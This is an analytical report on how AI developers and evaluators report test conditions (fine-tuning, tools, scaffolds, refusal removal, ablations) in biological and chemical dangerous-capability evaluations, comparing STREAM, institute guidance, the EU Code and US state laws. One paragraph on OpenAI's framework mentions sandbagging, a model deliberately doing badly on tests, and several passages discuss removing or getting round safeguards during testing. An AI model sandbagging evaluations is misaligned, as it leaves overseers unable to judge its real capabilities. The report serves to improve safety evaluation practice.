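Developers can report their test conditions using STREAM, a voluntary standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025. It includes a three-page template for developers to fill in. The team behind it includes people from METR, SecureBio and GovAI, and took advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

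STREAM covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capability. It only sketches the further reporting rules needed for uplift studies and probing by experts. It has 28 criteria, some of which apply only to certain kinds of test. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. Only information in the model report counts, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark designers' own paper.

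### STREAM's criteria on test conditions

Three criteria concern elicitation and a fourth concerns ablations:

| Criterion | Minimum (half a point) | Full credit (one point) |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Say which versions the testers used, whether any matches the released model, and whether each had full or reduced safeguards | If the testers used only other versions, also estimate how their capability differs from the released model's |
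| Active safeguards | Say which safeguards were on in each test and whether the testers tried to get round them | Also say how hard they tried, or why they didn't, and how far refusals affected the test |
| Elicitation methods | List the methods, including prompting and sampling; say whether the model had tools or a scaffold; describe any fine-tuning | Describe the methods in detail, including the fine-tuning dataset, how the testers designed the prompts, and the limits on time and tokens |
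| Ablations | Give results for major changes in conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, or say that nobody tested any | Give summary statistics for each condition, or explain why there were no ablations |

For agentic tasks, the minimum also includes a description of the scaffold or of how the testers developed it, and at least a high-level description of the tools and execution environment. If the scaffold is publicly available, naming it is enough.

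A high-level description can still leave out a lot. For example, "a web browser and a tool for running code" would fit both deep research and ChatGPT agent, even though their tools differ.

The requirement to describe the fine-tuning dataset is more demanding. McCaslin and colleagues argue that an account of the data and methods is far more informative than the words "custom fine-tuning". In the gpt-oss study, for example, OpenAI disclosed the gaps in its dataset, so readers can tell that fine-tuning on better data might have achieved more. Developers can keep dangerous details out of the public report if they provide an attestation.

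Under STREAM, a report has to say whether the model had tools and whether it had a scaffold, even if the answer is no, but it has to describe fine-tuning only "where applicable". The criterion on safeguards should reveal any version with refusals removed, but a developer that never trained its model on biology doesn't have to say so. So if a report doesn't mention fine-tuning on biology, readers can't be sure whether there was none or the developer left it out, though the developer could clear this up in one sentence.

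The total score can also hide missing test conditions. By a count of the criteria, 20 apply to a multiple-choice test with a human baseline. A report that met all of them except the four in the table would score 16 out of 20, assuming each counts equally. That score looks good even though the report would contain nothing about elicitation, so readers should check those four criteria separately.

### How an ablation can change a verdict

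To show what good reporting looks like, McCaslin and colleagues made up results for a fictional model:

| Elicitation | Limits on tokens and time | Sampling | Mean score (95% interval) | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | Mean of 5 runs | 47.3% (42.1–52.5) | 68.8% |
| More scaffolding | Standard | Mean of 5 runs | 52.6% (47.9–57.3) | 71.2% |
| More scaffolding | Extended | Best of 5 | 63.7% (58.9–68.5) | 81.9% |

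Suppose the developer had decided in advance that a mean score below 60% would rule out the dangerous capability. (This threshold is also invented.) Under standard elicitation, even the top of the interval is 7.5 points below the threshold, so a report with only the first row would support confidently ruling the capability out. More scaffolding raises the score but doesn't change that conclusion. In the third row, the mean is above 60%, so the developer can no longer rule the capability out. The interval still extends slightly below 60%, so the developer hasn't firmly established that the model has the capability either.

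The earlier inequality leads to the same conclusion. With a score of 47.3 and a danger line of 60, the developer needs to show that better elicitation could add less than 12.7 points. The conditions in the third row add 16.4 points. If the attacker in question could create those conditions, the first row's score can't be used to show that the model is below the danger line.

The third row changes both the budget and the sampling, so a reader can't tell how much of the extra 11.1 points came from each. Taking the best of five answers raises a score even if the model's individual answers are no better. A fourth row with the extended budget and an ordinary average would have separated the two effects. Under STREAM, a change in sampling alone is typically not enough to count as an ablation.

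The gain from scaffolding is also uncertain. The first two intervals overlap, and if the runs were independent, the 5.3-point difference would be only about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance.

Even under standard elicitation, the model's best run reached 68.8%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that maximum scores may deserve extra weight, because a single dangerous answer could do serious harm. A developer that applied the 60% line to the best run would have reached a different conclusion using only the first row, so it needs to state in advance which statistic the line applies to.

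None of the rows involves fine-tuning. For an open-weight model, that is probably the row readers would most want to see.

### A complete report of a weak test

STREAM is a standard for grading how well tests are reported, so readers have to judge the quality of the tests for themselves. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can meet the standard even if its evaluations are "highly flawed", and that nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe.

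On the published wording, a report could get full credit on all four criteria even if the test was a poor attempt to find out what the model can do. For example, a developer might test a refusal-removed version of its model with one plain prompt, no browser, no scaffold and a low token limit. It would report all of this accurately, along with the full prompt, how the testers wrote it, and every setting. It would estimate that this version is about as capable as the released model, based on their similar scores on a general science benchmark. It would also explain that the testers had no refusals to get round, because this version refused no questions, and that it ran no ablations because it was short of time.

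A full description of the test is still useful because it lets readers give the conclusion less weight and lets another tester repeat the test with a browser.

There are practical reasons why the standard asks only for disclosure. McCaslin and colleagues wanted different reviewers to grade the same report similarly, so they had five people score two real reports using a draft of the standard and then clarified the wording. Reviewers can usually agree on whether a report gives a token limit, but are more likely to disagree about whether the limit was high enough. The standard is also meant to add little work for companies that already test carefully.

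The developer's own judgement on that question would still help readers. Under STREAM, developers should report which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether they set those scores before the test. They should also report what evidence would prove their overall conclusions wrong. None of the 28 criteria specifically covers how many points higher the score might have been with better elicitation, although a conclusion that the model lacks the capability depends on that number.

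### Guidance from institutes and evaluators

Other guidance covers how to run the test. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, summarises the checklist that the institute's researchers follow. They set a baseline, run a pilot, check the setup for serious failures and aim to try every prompting technique that could help. They also compare what attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing could do.

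The researchers report both positive and negative results to colleagues in a consistent format, to share knowledge inside the institute. Failed attempts to raise a score are useful evidence about the elicitation gap, but the institute doesn't commit to publishing them in the summary. The summary's list of techniques includes tools, scaffolds, repeated answers and groups of models that criticise each other, but not fine-tuning.

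The institutes later agreed on shared guidance, *Best Practice*, dated July 2026 and hosted by Singapore's AI safety institute. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. For automated tests, *Best Practice* advises outside evaluators to record each change to a prompt or setting, why they made it, and how it affected the results. They should also keep a record of the settings they tried and discarded, say whether safeguards were on, and document any attempt to bypass them.

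Such a record would show how the testers arrived at their final setup, which STREAM's minimum does not require them to report. For example, testers might accurately report using "ReAct scaffold, web search, high reasoning effort", and the record would show whether they chose that combination after comparing it with others or used the first one that ran.

The network also warns that elicitation can make a score too high. If testers tune their prompts on the same questions they use for the final result, they may end up with prompts that happen to suit those questions. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest for the final test.

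That is hard to do with the small question sets common in biology. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so the split would leave 22 to 32 for the final test. For a model that answers about a quarter correctly, the margin of error would be about 15 to 18 percentage points either way. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of questions matters more. Testers with a small set could tune on a different set of similar questions, and should then report which ones they used.

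Some of the advice could weaken elicitation. The network recommends turning off internet access where it isn't essential, to stop models looking up the answers. This makes sense for a test of what a model knows, but in a test that imitates an attacker with a browser, it would remove a tool the attacker has.

The document doesn't cover agentic tests and refers readers elsewhere for scaffold design, so it gives evaluators little guidance on scaffolding, one of the conditions that can change a score most. It is mainly about keeping records, and though it asks evaluators to report reasoning effort with the results, it doesn't give a full list of what to publish.

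Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from one of the network's members, recommends that evaluators share at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends openness by default, but allows evaluators to hold back details that would help an attacker.

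The post's example settings are the model version, the temperature (which controls how random the answers are) and the prompts. It doesn't name fine-tuning, tools or scaffolds. In principle they are covered, because the post says evaluators should disclose any setting that could affect the results, but an evaluator relying on the examples could miss all three. The post also says evaluators should explain what kind of user the test represents, such as a typical customer or a malicious one. For a biological test, that would help readers judge whether the elicitation suited the attacker.

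The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organisations, has its own standard, AEF-1. SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has described publicly how it applies the standard. In its public reports, SecureBio says which scaffolds, tools and settings it used, which model configurations it could test, and for how long. It also asks developers for a version of the model without safety filters or safety training.

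SecureBio's account covers a problem that a list of methods can miss, which is that outside testers may not get the access they need to use a better setup. If SecureBio thinks its access was too limited, it says so in its report and explains how this probably affected its judgement of the risk. When it removes sensitive material from a report, it says whether the removal affects the conclusions. Developers can't make it remove results for being unfavourable.

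SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 in some ways. It keeps some test questions entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest. If a model does much better on the questions that outsiders have seen, its developer may have trained it on them. SecureBio also publishes corrections and, where public disclosure is appropriate, releases its own report alongside the developer's. None of its stated practices involves training a model further on biology, so SecureBio could follow them all and still leave worst-case fine-tuning untested.

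The institutes haven't settled how much evaluators should publish or how flexible a report template should be. UK AISI still considers what to share about methods an open question, because openness can conflict with the need to keep others from reproducing a dangerous capability. A fixed template makes reports easier to compare, but according to the Canadian post, overly rigid rules can encourage gaming.

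### The EU's Code of Practice

All of that guidance is voluntary. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary too, but developers of the most advanced models can follow it to meet their legal obligations under the EU's AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, covers dangerous capabilities.

Unlike STREAM, the Code sets a standard for the testing itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the relevant appendix, which requires companies that sign to use elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art and matches both the abilities of likely attackers and the model's expected use. The examples include fine-tuning, tools, scaffolding and more computing time. A signatory that ran the weak test described above would struggle to claim it had met this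 requirement, however fully it reported the test.

Signatories must also give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, before putting a model on the market. The report must explain how they elicited the model's capabilities and how the scores compare across model versions and test settings. These requirements come close to combining STREAM's elicitation and ablation criteria, although the Code has no equivalent of STREAM's detailed list.

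There are several exceptions:

- **Routine checks.** During development, companies can run "lighter-touch" evaluations that don't have to meet the appendix on testing.
- **Simpler methods.** A company doesn't need state-of-the-art methods if a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk.
- **Level of detail.** The documentation should be proportionate to the risk, so a model that looks less dangerous may come with a shorter account.
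- **Small companies.** The EU may exempt them from some of the reporting.

The exceptions that allow simpler methods and less detail could become circular. A weak test makes a model look safe, and that apparent safety then seems to justify both the weak test and a brief description of it. The word "conclusively" should prevent this if the AI Office takes it seriously, because a low score from a weak setup doesn't conclusively rule anything out.

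The public sees much less than the AI Office. EU confidentiality rules cover what companies send to the AI Office. The Code calls for companies to publish a summary of the Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it. The AI Office might therefore have a complete account of the elicitation while the public learns only that the company tested the model "with tools".

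This arrangement depends on the regulator having enough experts to notice a weak setup. When the Commission published the chapter, the independent experts who led its drafting called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and said it needed many more exceptional technical staff.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts more emphasis on public disclosure. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The risks covered by the law include a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

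The law doesn't specifically require the developer to describe fine-tuning, tools or scaffolds. A summary that says only "We tested the model for biological risk and it stayed below our threshold" might be thin, but the list of required summaries doesn't plainly call for the test conditions. The developer can also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe the redaction and give a reason where it can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

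SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, and this prohibition may matter more for negative verdicts. Someone could argue that "the model lacks this capability" is misleading if the company knew that its testers had barely tried to bring the capability out. There is an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and a company that published its test conditions would be better able to defend itself on those grounds.

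The original version of the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, would have covered elicitation much more directly. Large developers would have had to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and keep those records for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterwards. The records would have had to include the fine-tuning, tools and scaffold, because nobody can replicate a test without knowing about them. The bill didn't require developers to publish these records, only a redacted version of their safety protocol.

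The state later amended the Act to bring it closer to California's law, so the 2025 wording may not match what developers have to do once the Act takes effect in January 2027. That wording is useful mainly as an example of how a law can require a record of elicitation without listing every technique.

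## What do reports on closed models disclose?

Outsiders can't download a closed model and retest it as they like, so readers depend heavily on what its developer reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) graded the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. The companies had published these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the grades describe practice in spring 2025.

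The three reports were among the most detailed of their time. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or too little about biology to grade. Even OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report because it didn't consider the model a frontier model, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

For most tests, two of the three authors graded the report independently and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, usually by consensus and occasionally by majority vote. For Gemini, only one did the first round of grading because time was short. The three sent their conclusions to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalising the grades. They had also helped write STREAM, so they knew the criteria well but were not neutral about which details matter. They accept that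 other graders could reasonably disagree with some of their judgements.

Of the 23 criteria they counted, at least one report partly met 16 and at least one fully met 8. (STREAM's full list of 28 includes alternatives, such as separate criteria for human and automated graders.) Those totals combine the best grade for each criterion from any test in any of the reports. No single report did nearly as well:

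| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Open-ended protocol questions | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of laboratory troubleshooting questions. Only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for its result, but it left out the human scores that OpenAI and Anthropic included. Giving both would have improved all three reports.

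No report met any of the other seven criteria, including the one on elicitation methods. Many reports gave some basic information about elicitation, but a report earned partial credit only if it included everything in STREAM's minimum. By this count, none of the three met that minimum for any test. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may leave these details out because they could help an attacker or a competitor.

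None of the reports stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusions. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but not how it would combine the results to reach a higher or lower verdict. Readers need the elicitation methods to estimate how much higher a score might have been, and a threshold to tell how much higher it would have needed to be to change the conclusion.

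### How the answer format hid an improvement

Test results can mislead even when a report discloses the test conditions. In its o3 report, OpenAI stated that it had used a multiple-choice version of the virology test with one correct answer per question. On that version, o3 scored 59%, the same as OpenAI's earlier model o1, which could lead readers to conclude that o3 was no better at virology.

SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, in which the model must pick every correct answer and no wrong ones. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling and could no longer separate the models. The two versions also had slightly different questions, which may account for part of the change.

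SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. But OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier format might hide an improvement. It did clearly explain its change of format for the protocol questions.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers of its report could see that the model had improved but not how it compared with experts. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The virology comparison favors Gemini because the expert score came from a harder version of the test.

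Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, but they graded only three and recommend repeating the exercise on newer releases.

### What SecureBio disclosed about GPT-5.5

By spring 2026 OpenAI was running a broader set of tests. The table of contents of its GPT-5.5 report lists seven in-house biology and chemistry tests, a bug bounty, and outside evaluations by SecureBio and the US government's CAISI. The report describes the SecureBio evaluation in less than a page.

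SecureBio published its own, much longer account. The table shows how fully it covers nine test conditions.

| Condition | Disclosure | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Stated | Two "pre-release checkpoints" of GPT-5.5; the knowledge tests used the later one |
| Refusal-removed version | Partly stated | Content filtering "was disabled", but the model could still refuse; no refusal-removed version is mentioned |
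| Domain fine-tuning | Not stated | None mentioned |
| Browsing | Partly stated | "Web search" for all nine protein-design tasks; not mentioned for the knowledge tests |
| Code execution | Partly stated | "Python, bash" for the agentic tasks; not mentioned for the knowledge tests |
| Scaffold | Partly stated | A "ReAct agent harness" for one set of agentic tasks; only the name of the testing software for the other |
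| Budget | Partly stated | "xhigh thinking" on the knowledge tests and at least ten runs per test; no token or time limits in the main text |
| Ablations | Not stated | Some scores with and without refused runs, which changes only the scoring |
| Outside testers' access | Stated | "April 2nd through April 9th, 2026" |

This is one outside assessment, so the table is no guide to how much Anthropic, Google or Meta disclose about their own flagship models.

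The gaps matter little for the knowledge tests, because GPT-5.5 did so well on them. It scored 52% on the virology test, higher than every human expert who had taken it, and refused none of the questions. It also outscored all but one of the experts on SecureBio's tests of molecular biology, human pathogens and rare specialist knowledge, and that expert had answered only two questions. GPT-5.5 might have scored higher with a browser or more training, but the reported scores are enough to show that it beats experts on such questions.

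The refusals of other models make comparisons harder. On the specialist test, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, but counting refusals as wrong answers would reverse their order. GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions, and SecureBio drops these before calculating its score. Counting them as wrong would lower the score to about 48%. GPT-5.5 refused 4.9%, so it would score at least 50.6%.

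Neither dropping refused questions nor counting them as errors is clearly right. A model that refuses the most sensitive questions may also be refusing the hardest ones, so dropping them could make it look more knowledgeable than it is. Counting refusals as errors marks a model wrong on questions it may have been able to answer. The problem is worst for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90% of the questions on human pathogens. It outscored GPT-5.5 on the few it answered, but that is weak evidence of how it would have done on the whole test.

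### Refusals in the agentic tasks

SecureBio ran the agentic tasks with OpenAI's content filter off, but GPT-5.5 had still been trained to refuse some requests. On most of a set of nine tasks that involve designing a protein with specialised software, the model refused so often that SecureBio found it difficult to draw conclusions from the few remaining runs.

Some refusals were partial. The model said it could not help, then offered an alternative that solved some or all of the original task. On one task, every run contained a refusal, yet the average score was above zero. A reader who saw only the refusal rate would therefore overestimate how much help the model withheld. SecureBio's corrected scores exclude every run with a refusal, even if the model then answered correctly.

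SecureBio ran three more agentic tasks, including the robot task that Liu and colleagues used. GPT-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.4 on all three but did not set a record on any. Staff who read the transcripts saw strong biological reasoning but also simple mistakes in using the tools, such as incorrect indentation in a Python script. A scaffold that checked each script before submission might have caught those mistakes, so the scores may understate what the model could do with slightly better software.

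Three biologists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience also questioned the models by hand for about 22 hours. The models' scientific reasoning impressed them, but the models refused so many questions in two of the biologists' specialties that the biologists couldn't establish how much the models knew about those fields. SecureBio wrote that it had not systematically tested how well the safeguards would withstand a determined user, and it did not clear the model. It concluded that the potential to help experts plan sophisticated work remained a critical concern.

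A refusal-removed version, which SecureBio's policy is to request, would have answered many of these questions.

Help from the developer can also improve an outside test. For the tests in *SecureBio's GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI suggested ways to get the most out of the model, while SecureBio kept control of its methods. The developer usually knows best which settings suit a new model, and outsiders with only a week of access have little time to find out. But a developer that wants a reassuring result has no incentive to offer its best advice, so it matters that testers can try other approaches.

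### OpenAI's promise to test fine-tuned models

None of these disclosures covers training a closed model further on biology to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI once promised to do that in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which it published in December 2023 and replaced with a second version in April 2025. The table compares the two versions' instructions for testers.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
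|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Test versions fine-tuned for each "particular misuse vector" | Match the testing to attackers' access, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released" |
| Refusals | Test the model both without and with its safeguards | Use a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds |
| Prompts and scaffolds | Use "highly-performant, tailored prompts" where appropriate | Use the best scaffolds available |
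| Timing | Test before, during and after training, including whenever effective computing power more than doubles | Test before each deployment that the framework covers |

In the first version, OpenAI (2023) explained that fine-tuning might better bring out a model's abilities in a particular area of risk. It wanted to test against the "worst case" it knew of, whether or not it planned to release the weights. In the second version's passage on test methods, OpenAI mentions fine-tuning only as an example of a method for models whose weights it will release.

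Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, had already reviewed the company's public reports in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. He praised OpenAI as the only company to have committed to testing versions trained for specific dangerous tasks, but found it unclear from the reports whether it was doing so. He argued that companies that skip such tests underestimate their models' risks.

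One commenter on the post, who said he was on a team that helped start dangerous-capability testing in 2022, recalled warning then that the whole effort would be "worse than useless" if companies never made fine-tuning an important part of it. That is too strong if companies describe their tests honestly. In the earlier invented example, a weak test lowered a reader's estimate from 30% to 21%, which is slightly better than having no test. But a weak test is worse than useless if people mistake it for a strong one and relax their safeguards.

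Another commenter objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, because users later improve the model with scaffolds. Adler agreed, but replied that companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either. OpenAI has since published a separate report on GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the biology model it made from GPT-5.5. The report omits results for abilities outside biology because they are comparable to GPT-5.5's. Comparing the two models on the same biology tests would give some idea of what extra biology training adds, though OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to help scientists rather than to find the worst case.

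### OpenAI's reply, and whether it answers the criticism

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run tests with fine-tuning only on older, less capable models (summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). OpenAI's report on o3-mini mentions that GPT-4o could solve a specific biological task after fine-tuning, but gives no such result for a newer model. This omission is worrying because a stronger model might have learned the same task more easily.

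Testers also had only days to evaluate o3, whereas GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing. Fine-tuned tests are among the first things a company would drop under such a deadline because they require custom datasets, training and outside experts.

Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI added that no standard requires steps such as fine-tuning, and that it follows best practices and documents them transparently. It was right about the standards, but it had promised fine-tuning in its own framework. The claim about transparency is also hard to reconcile with Reed and colleagues' finding that the o3 report, published that same month, did not meet STREAM's minimum for describing elicitation.

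Goldman and Kahn report that when the second version of the framework came out, Adler wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he told followers he was happy overall to see the update. He objected that the framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. This is true for closed models, but OpenAI is still expected under the framework to run such tests before it releases a model's weights, and that summer it ran its most thorough known fine-tuning study on gpt-oss.

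One reasonable argument for the narrower rule is that attackers can't retrain a model if OpenAI keeps its weights secure and doesn't let customers fine-tune it. A worst-case fine-tuning test would then measure a danger that doesn't exist yet. Fine-tuning might also make little difference to the test results, since extra biology training in the gpt-oss study raised the debugging scores only slightly.

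But fine-tuning has a second use that doesn't depend on what an attacker can do. A modest amount of training can reveal an ability that the testers' prompts fail to bring out, and a prompt or scaffold that someone discovers later might bring out the same ability without any training. Tests of a fine-tuned version would help the developer estimate G_max, the most that better elicitation could raise the score. Developers can't use the gpt-oss results as that estimate for a larger model with different training.

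In the second version, OpenAI also recognises that a model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. If this becomes a problem, OpenAI plans either to use elicitation that overcomes it or to assume a cautiously high score instead of using the measured one. The second option amounts to adding an allowance for the elicitation gap, and OpenAI could do the same for a model that it has not tested very hard.

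Another rule in the second version makes the original test more important. If OpenAI has decided that a model is below High, it will ordinarily not require extra safety measures for a version it fine-tunes later, unless it has reason to expect a significant increase in capability. A finding that a model is below High, reached without fine-tuning, can therefore also apply to a fine-tuned version. This is sensible for a minor change to the model's style, but training on biology might raise the capability, and it could trigger a new assessment only if staff recognised that.

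The second version of OpenAI's framework commits the company to publishing the scope of its testing and the capability evaluations for each category of risk, but allows it to summarise or redact them. The commitment doesn't specifically mention fine-tuning, tools or scaffolds. OpenAI could settle both points in its planned revision of the framework.

### Why "custom fine-tuning" is not enough

Suppose OpenAI had kept its promise and a report stated that testers had used "custom fine-tuning" and the model still scored below the danger line. Readers would know that someone had trained the model further, but not what for. The same phrase could describe several different tests, and a low score would mean something different in each:

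| What the testers did | What a low score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Trained the model to stop refusing | Refusals were not the main reason for the low score |
| Trained it on general biology | More background knowledge of that kind was not enough |
| Trained it on tasks similar to the test | The model struggled even after practice |
| Trained it to use a browser or other tools | Lack of practice with those tools was not the main problem |

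The third result would usually be the most reassuring, and the first would leave most of the elicitation gap unexplored.

The amount of training also affects the result. If the score was still rising when the testers stopped, it shows how far they got before time or money ran out. If it had levelled off, more of the same training would probably have added little. The quality of the training examples can also decide the result, because a model that learns nothing from poor examples might have learned a lot from good ones.

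A high score can be just as hard to interpret. GPT-4o solved its biological task after fine-tuning. If testers trained it on many solved examples of that task, the result shows that the model can learn from such examples, and the danger depends on whether an attacker could get them. The result is more worrying if the testers used more general training data.

The gpt-oss report avoids most of these ambiguities. OpenAI stated which attacker it was imitating and which skill it had focused on, described the gaps in its data, and gave scores after each stage.

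### Why the released version needs testing too

Testing only a version of a model with refusals removed can understate its capability. Refusals can hide what a model knows, but the refusal-removed version sometimes scores lower than the model the public gets. In OpenAI's report on o1, which McCaslin and colleagues use as an example, the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests.

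A refusal-removed version may score lower than the released model for reasons other than damage from the training that removes refusals. The developer may have made it from an earlier checkpoint, so it missed some of the training that improved the released model. On a short test, the difference may also be due to chance.

The same thing happened with gpt-oss, where removing refusals lowered the score on the protocol questions from 26.5% to 22.5%. Both scores are lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve, because an attacker could use either version. The better bound is the higher of the two:

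S* ≥ max(S(released), S(refusal-removed))

Taking the higher of two scores slightly overstates a model's ability, because the higher score is more likely to have been raised by chance. On a test with 108 questions and scores in this range, the bias should be about two points. A developer can accept it when deciding whether a model is safe, because overestimating ability is the more cautious error.

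The released version's scores can also suggest that removing refusals weakened the model. This is likely if the released version refuses few questions and scores higher than the refusal-removed version, whose scores on more sensitive tests may then be too low as well. Testers can't check this directly on questions that the released version refuses, but they can compare the two versions on harmless biology questions of similar difficulty and report the difference.

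Both versions may differ from the product people eventually use. For o3-mini, OpenAI reported results for named checkpoints, including a "near-final" one, and warned that the production model's scores might differ because of later updates and changes to its instructions. A former technical employee told the Financial Times that testing checkpoints instead of the final model was bad practice. OpenAI responded that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. Publishing a few scores from both the checkpoints and the finished models would let readers check that claim.

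Published scores can be wrong because of mistakes in the test setup. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised some of GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had run the original tests with the wrong configuration. Outsiders are more likely to spot such an error in a biology test if the report lists the settings.

### Which verdicts depend on the missing details

In the o3 report, OpenAI stated that its Safety Advisory Group had determined that o3 and o4-mini "do not reach the High threshold" in biology or either of the other two categories. Negative verdicts like this one depend more on the test conditions than other verdicts do. OpenAI published the report one day after the second version of the framework, so the narrower rule on fine-tuning already applied.

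The verdict on o3 also affected the assessment of gpt-oss, because OpenAI later used o3 as the main comparison for it. If better elicitation would have shown that o3 was above the High threshold, a gpt-oss score below o3's would have been much less reassuring. An omission in one report can therefore weaken the conclusions of a later one if the earlier model isn't retested.

Omissions matter less once a developer treats the threshold as crossed, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.6. The company then has to apply the stronger safeguards anyway, so a higher score from a better scaffold would make no practical difference. Readers have more reason to ask how well those safeguards work. SecureBio's GPT-5.5 results don't fully show this, because its testers had switched off a content filter meant to protect the public version.

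In the same report, a developer can treat a lower threshold as crossed and judge that the model has not reached a higher one. Anthropic already treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds, according to MCNAIR, whose members reviewed the company's assessment. But Anthropic judges that the model has not reached the next level, CB-2, at which a model could substitute for expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work.

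A negative verdict about experts requires more thorough elicitation than one about novices. Experts can write their own scaffolds, operate specialised biological software and recognise a good answer among many bad ones. In the earlier notation, the set A of conditions the attacker could create is larger for experts, so the best score they could reach may exceed the testers' score by more. A test with a browser and a standard scaffold might fairly measure what a novice could get from a model but greatly underestimate what a virologist could.

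MCNAIR encourages Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with outside partners, run larger tests with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. To its knowledge, the newest automated CB-2 test was an RNA design task that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, about three months before Mythos 5.1. An old test can still be useful, but not for showing whether a new model is better once models score near the test's maximum.

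Readers also need to know which version of the model Anthropic tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable's extra safeguards stop it from carrying out certain tasks in fields such as biology. A low biology score is therefore better evidence of a missing ability if it comes from Mythos, because Fable's score could reflect the safeguards. Mythos would still count as a refusal-removed version only if Anthropic had also removed its trained refusals.

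Developers can also judge a new model partly by their assessment of an older one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. It then compares the two models' alignment risk, meaning the danger from a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. If a developer argued the same way about biology, readers would need the test conditions for both models. They would also need biology scores for each, because a model that is no better overall could still be better at biology.

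## Can the conditions be disclosed without helping an attacker?

Developers have two reasons for leaving test conditions out of a report. An account of how testers made a model better at biology might help an attacker do the same. Developers may also want to keep the training methods and software used in a test secret, if these are part of what they sell.

The misuse argument covers information hazards and attention hazards. An information hazard is a detail that is dangerous in itself, such as a working way past a safeguard. An attention hazard is a fact that points attackers towards something they might not have tried. Most of the information readers need is not hazardous in either way. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that testers fine-tuned a model for several weeks on general biology, since fine-tuning is a well-known technique and biology is the obvious subject. The exact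 data and training settings are more sensitive, because they could save an attacker the expert time and failed attempts it takes to find a combination that works.

Commercial secrecy covers much more, whether or not the information is dangerous. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. In these excerpts, confidential information includes OpenAI's products, programming techniques and research, as well as anything an unreleased model produces. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

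Who can see a withheld detail also depends on whether it is hazardous or commercially valuable. A developer can probably trust a rival AI company with a hazardous detail, but would not want to give it a valuable training method. An outside reviewer bound to secrecy can see both. A developer that withholds something should state which reason applies, so that readers can tell whether the secrecy protects the public or mainly protects the company.

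### The Forum's tiers and STREAM's attestations

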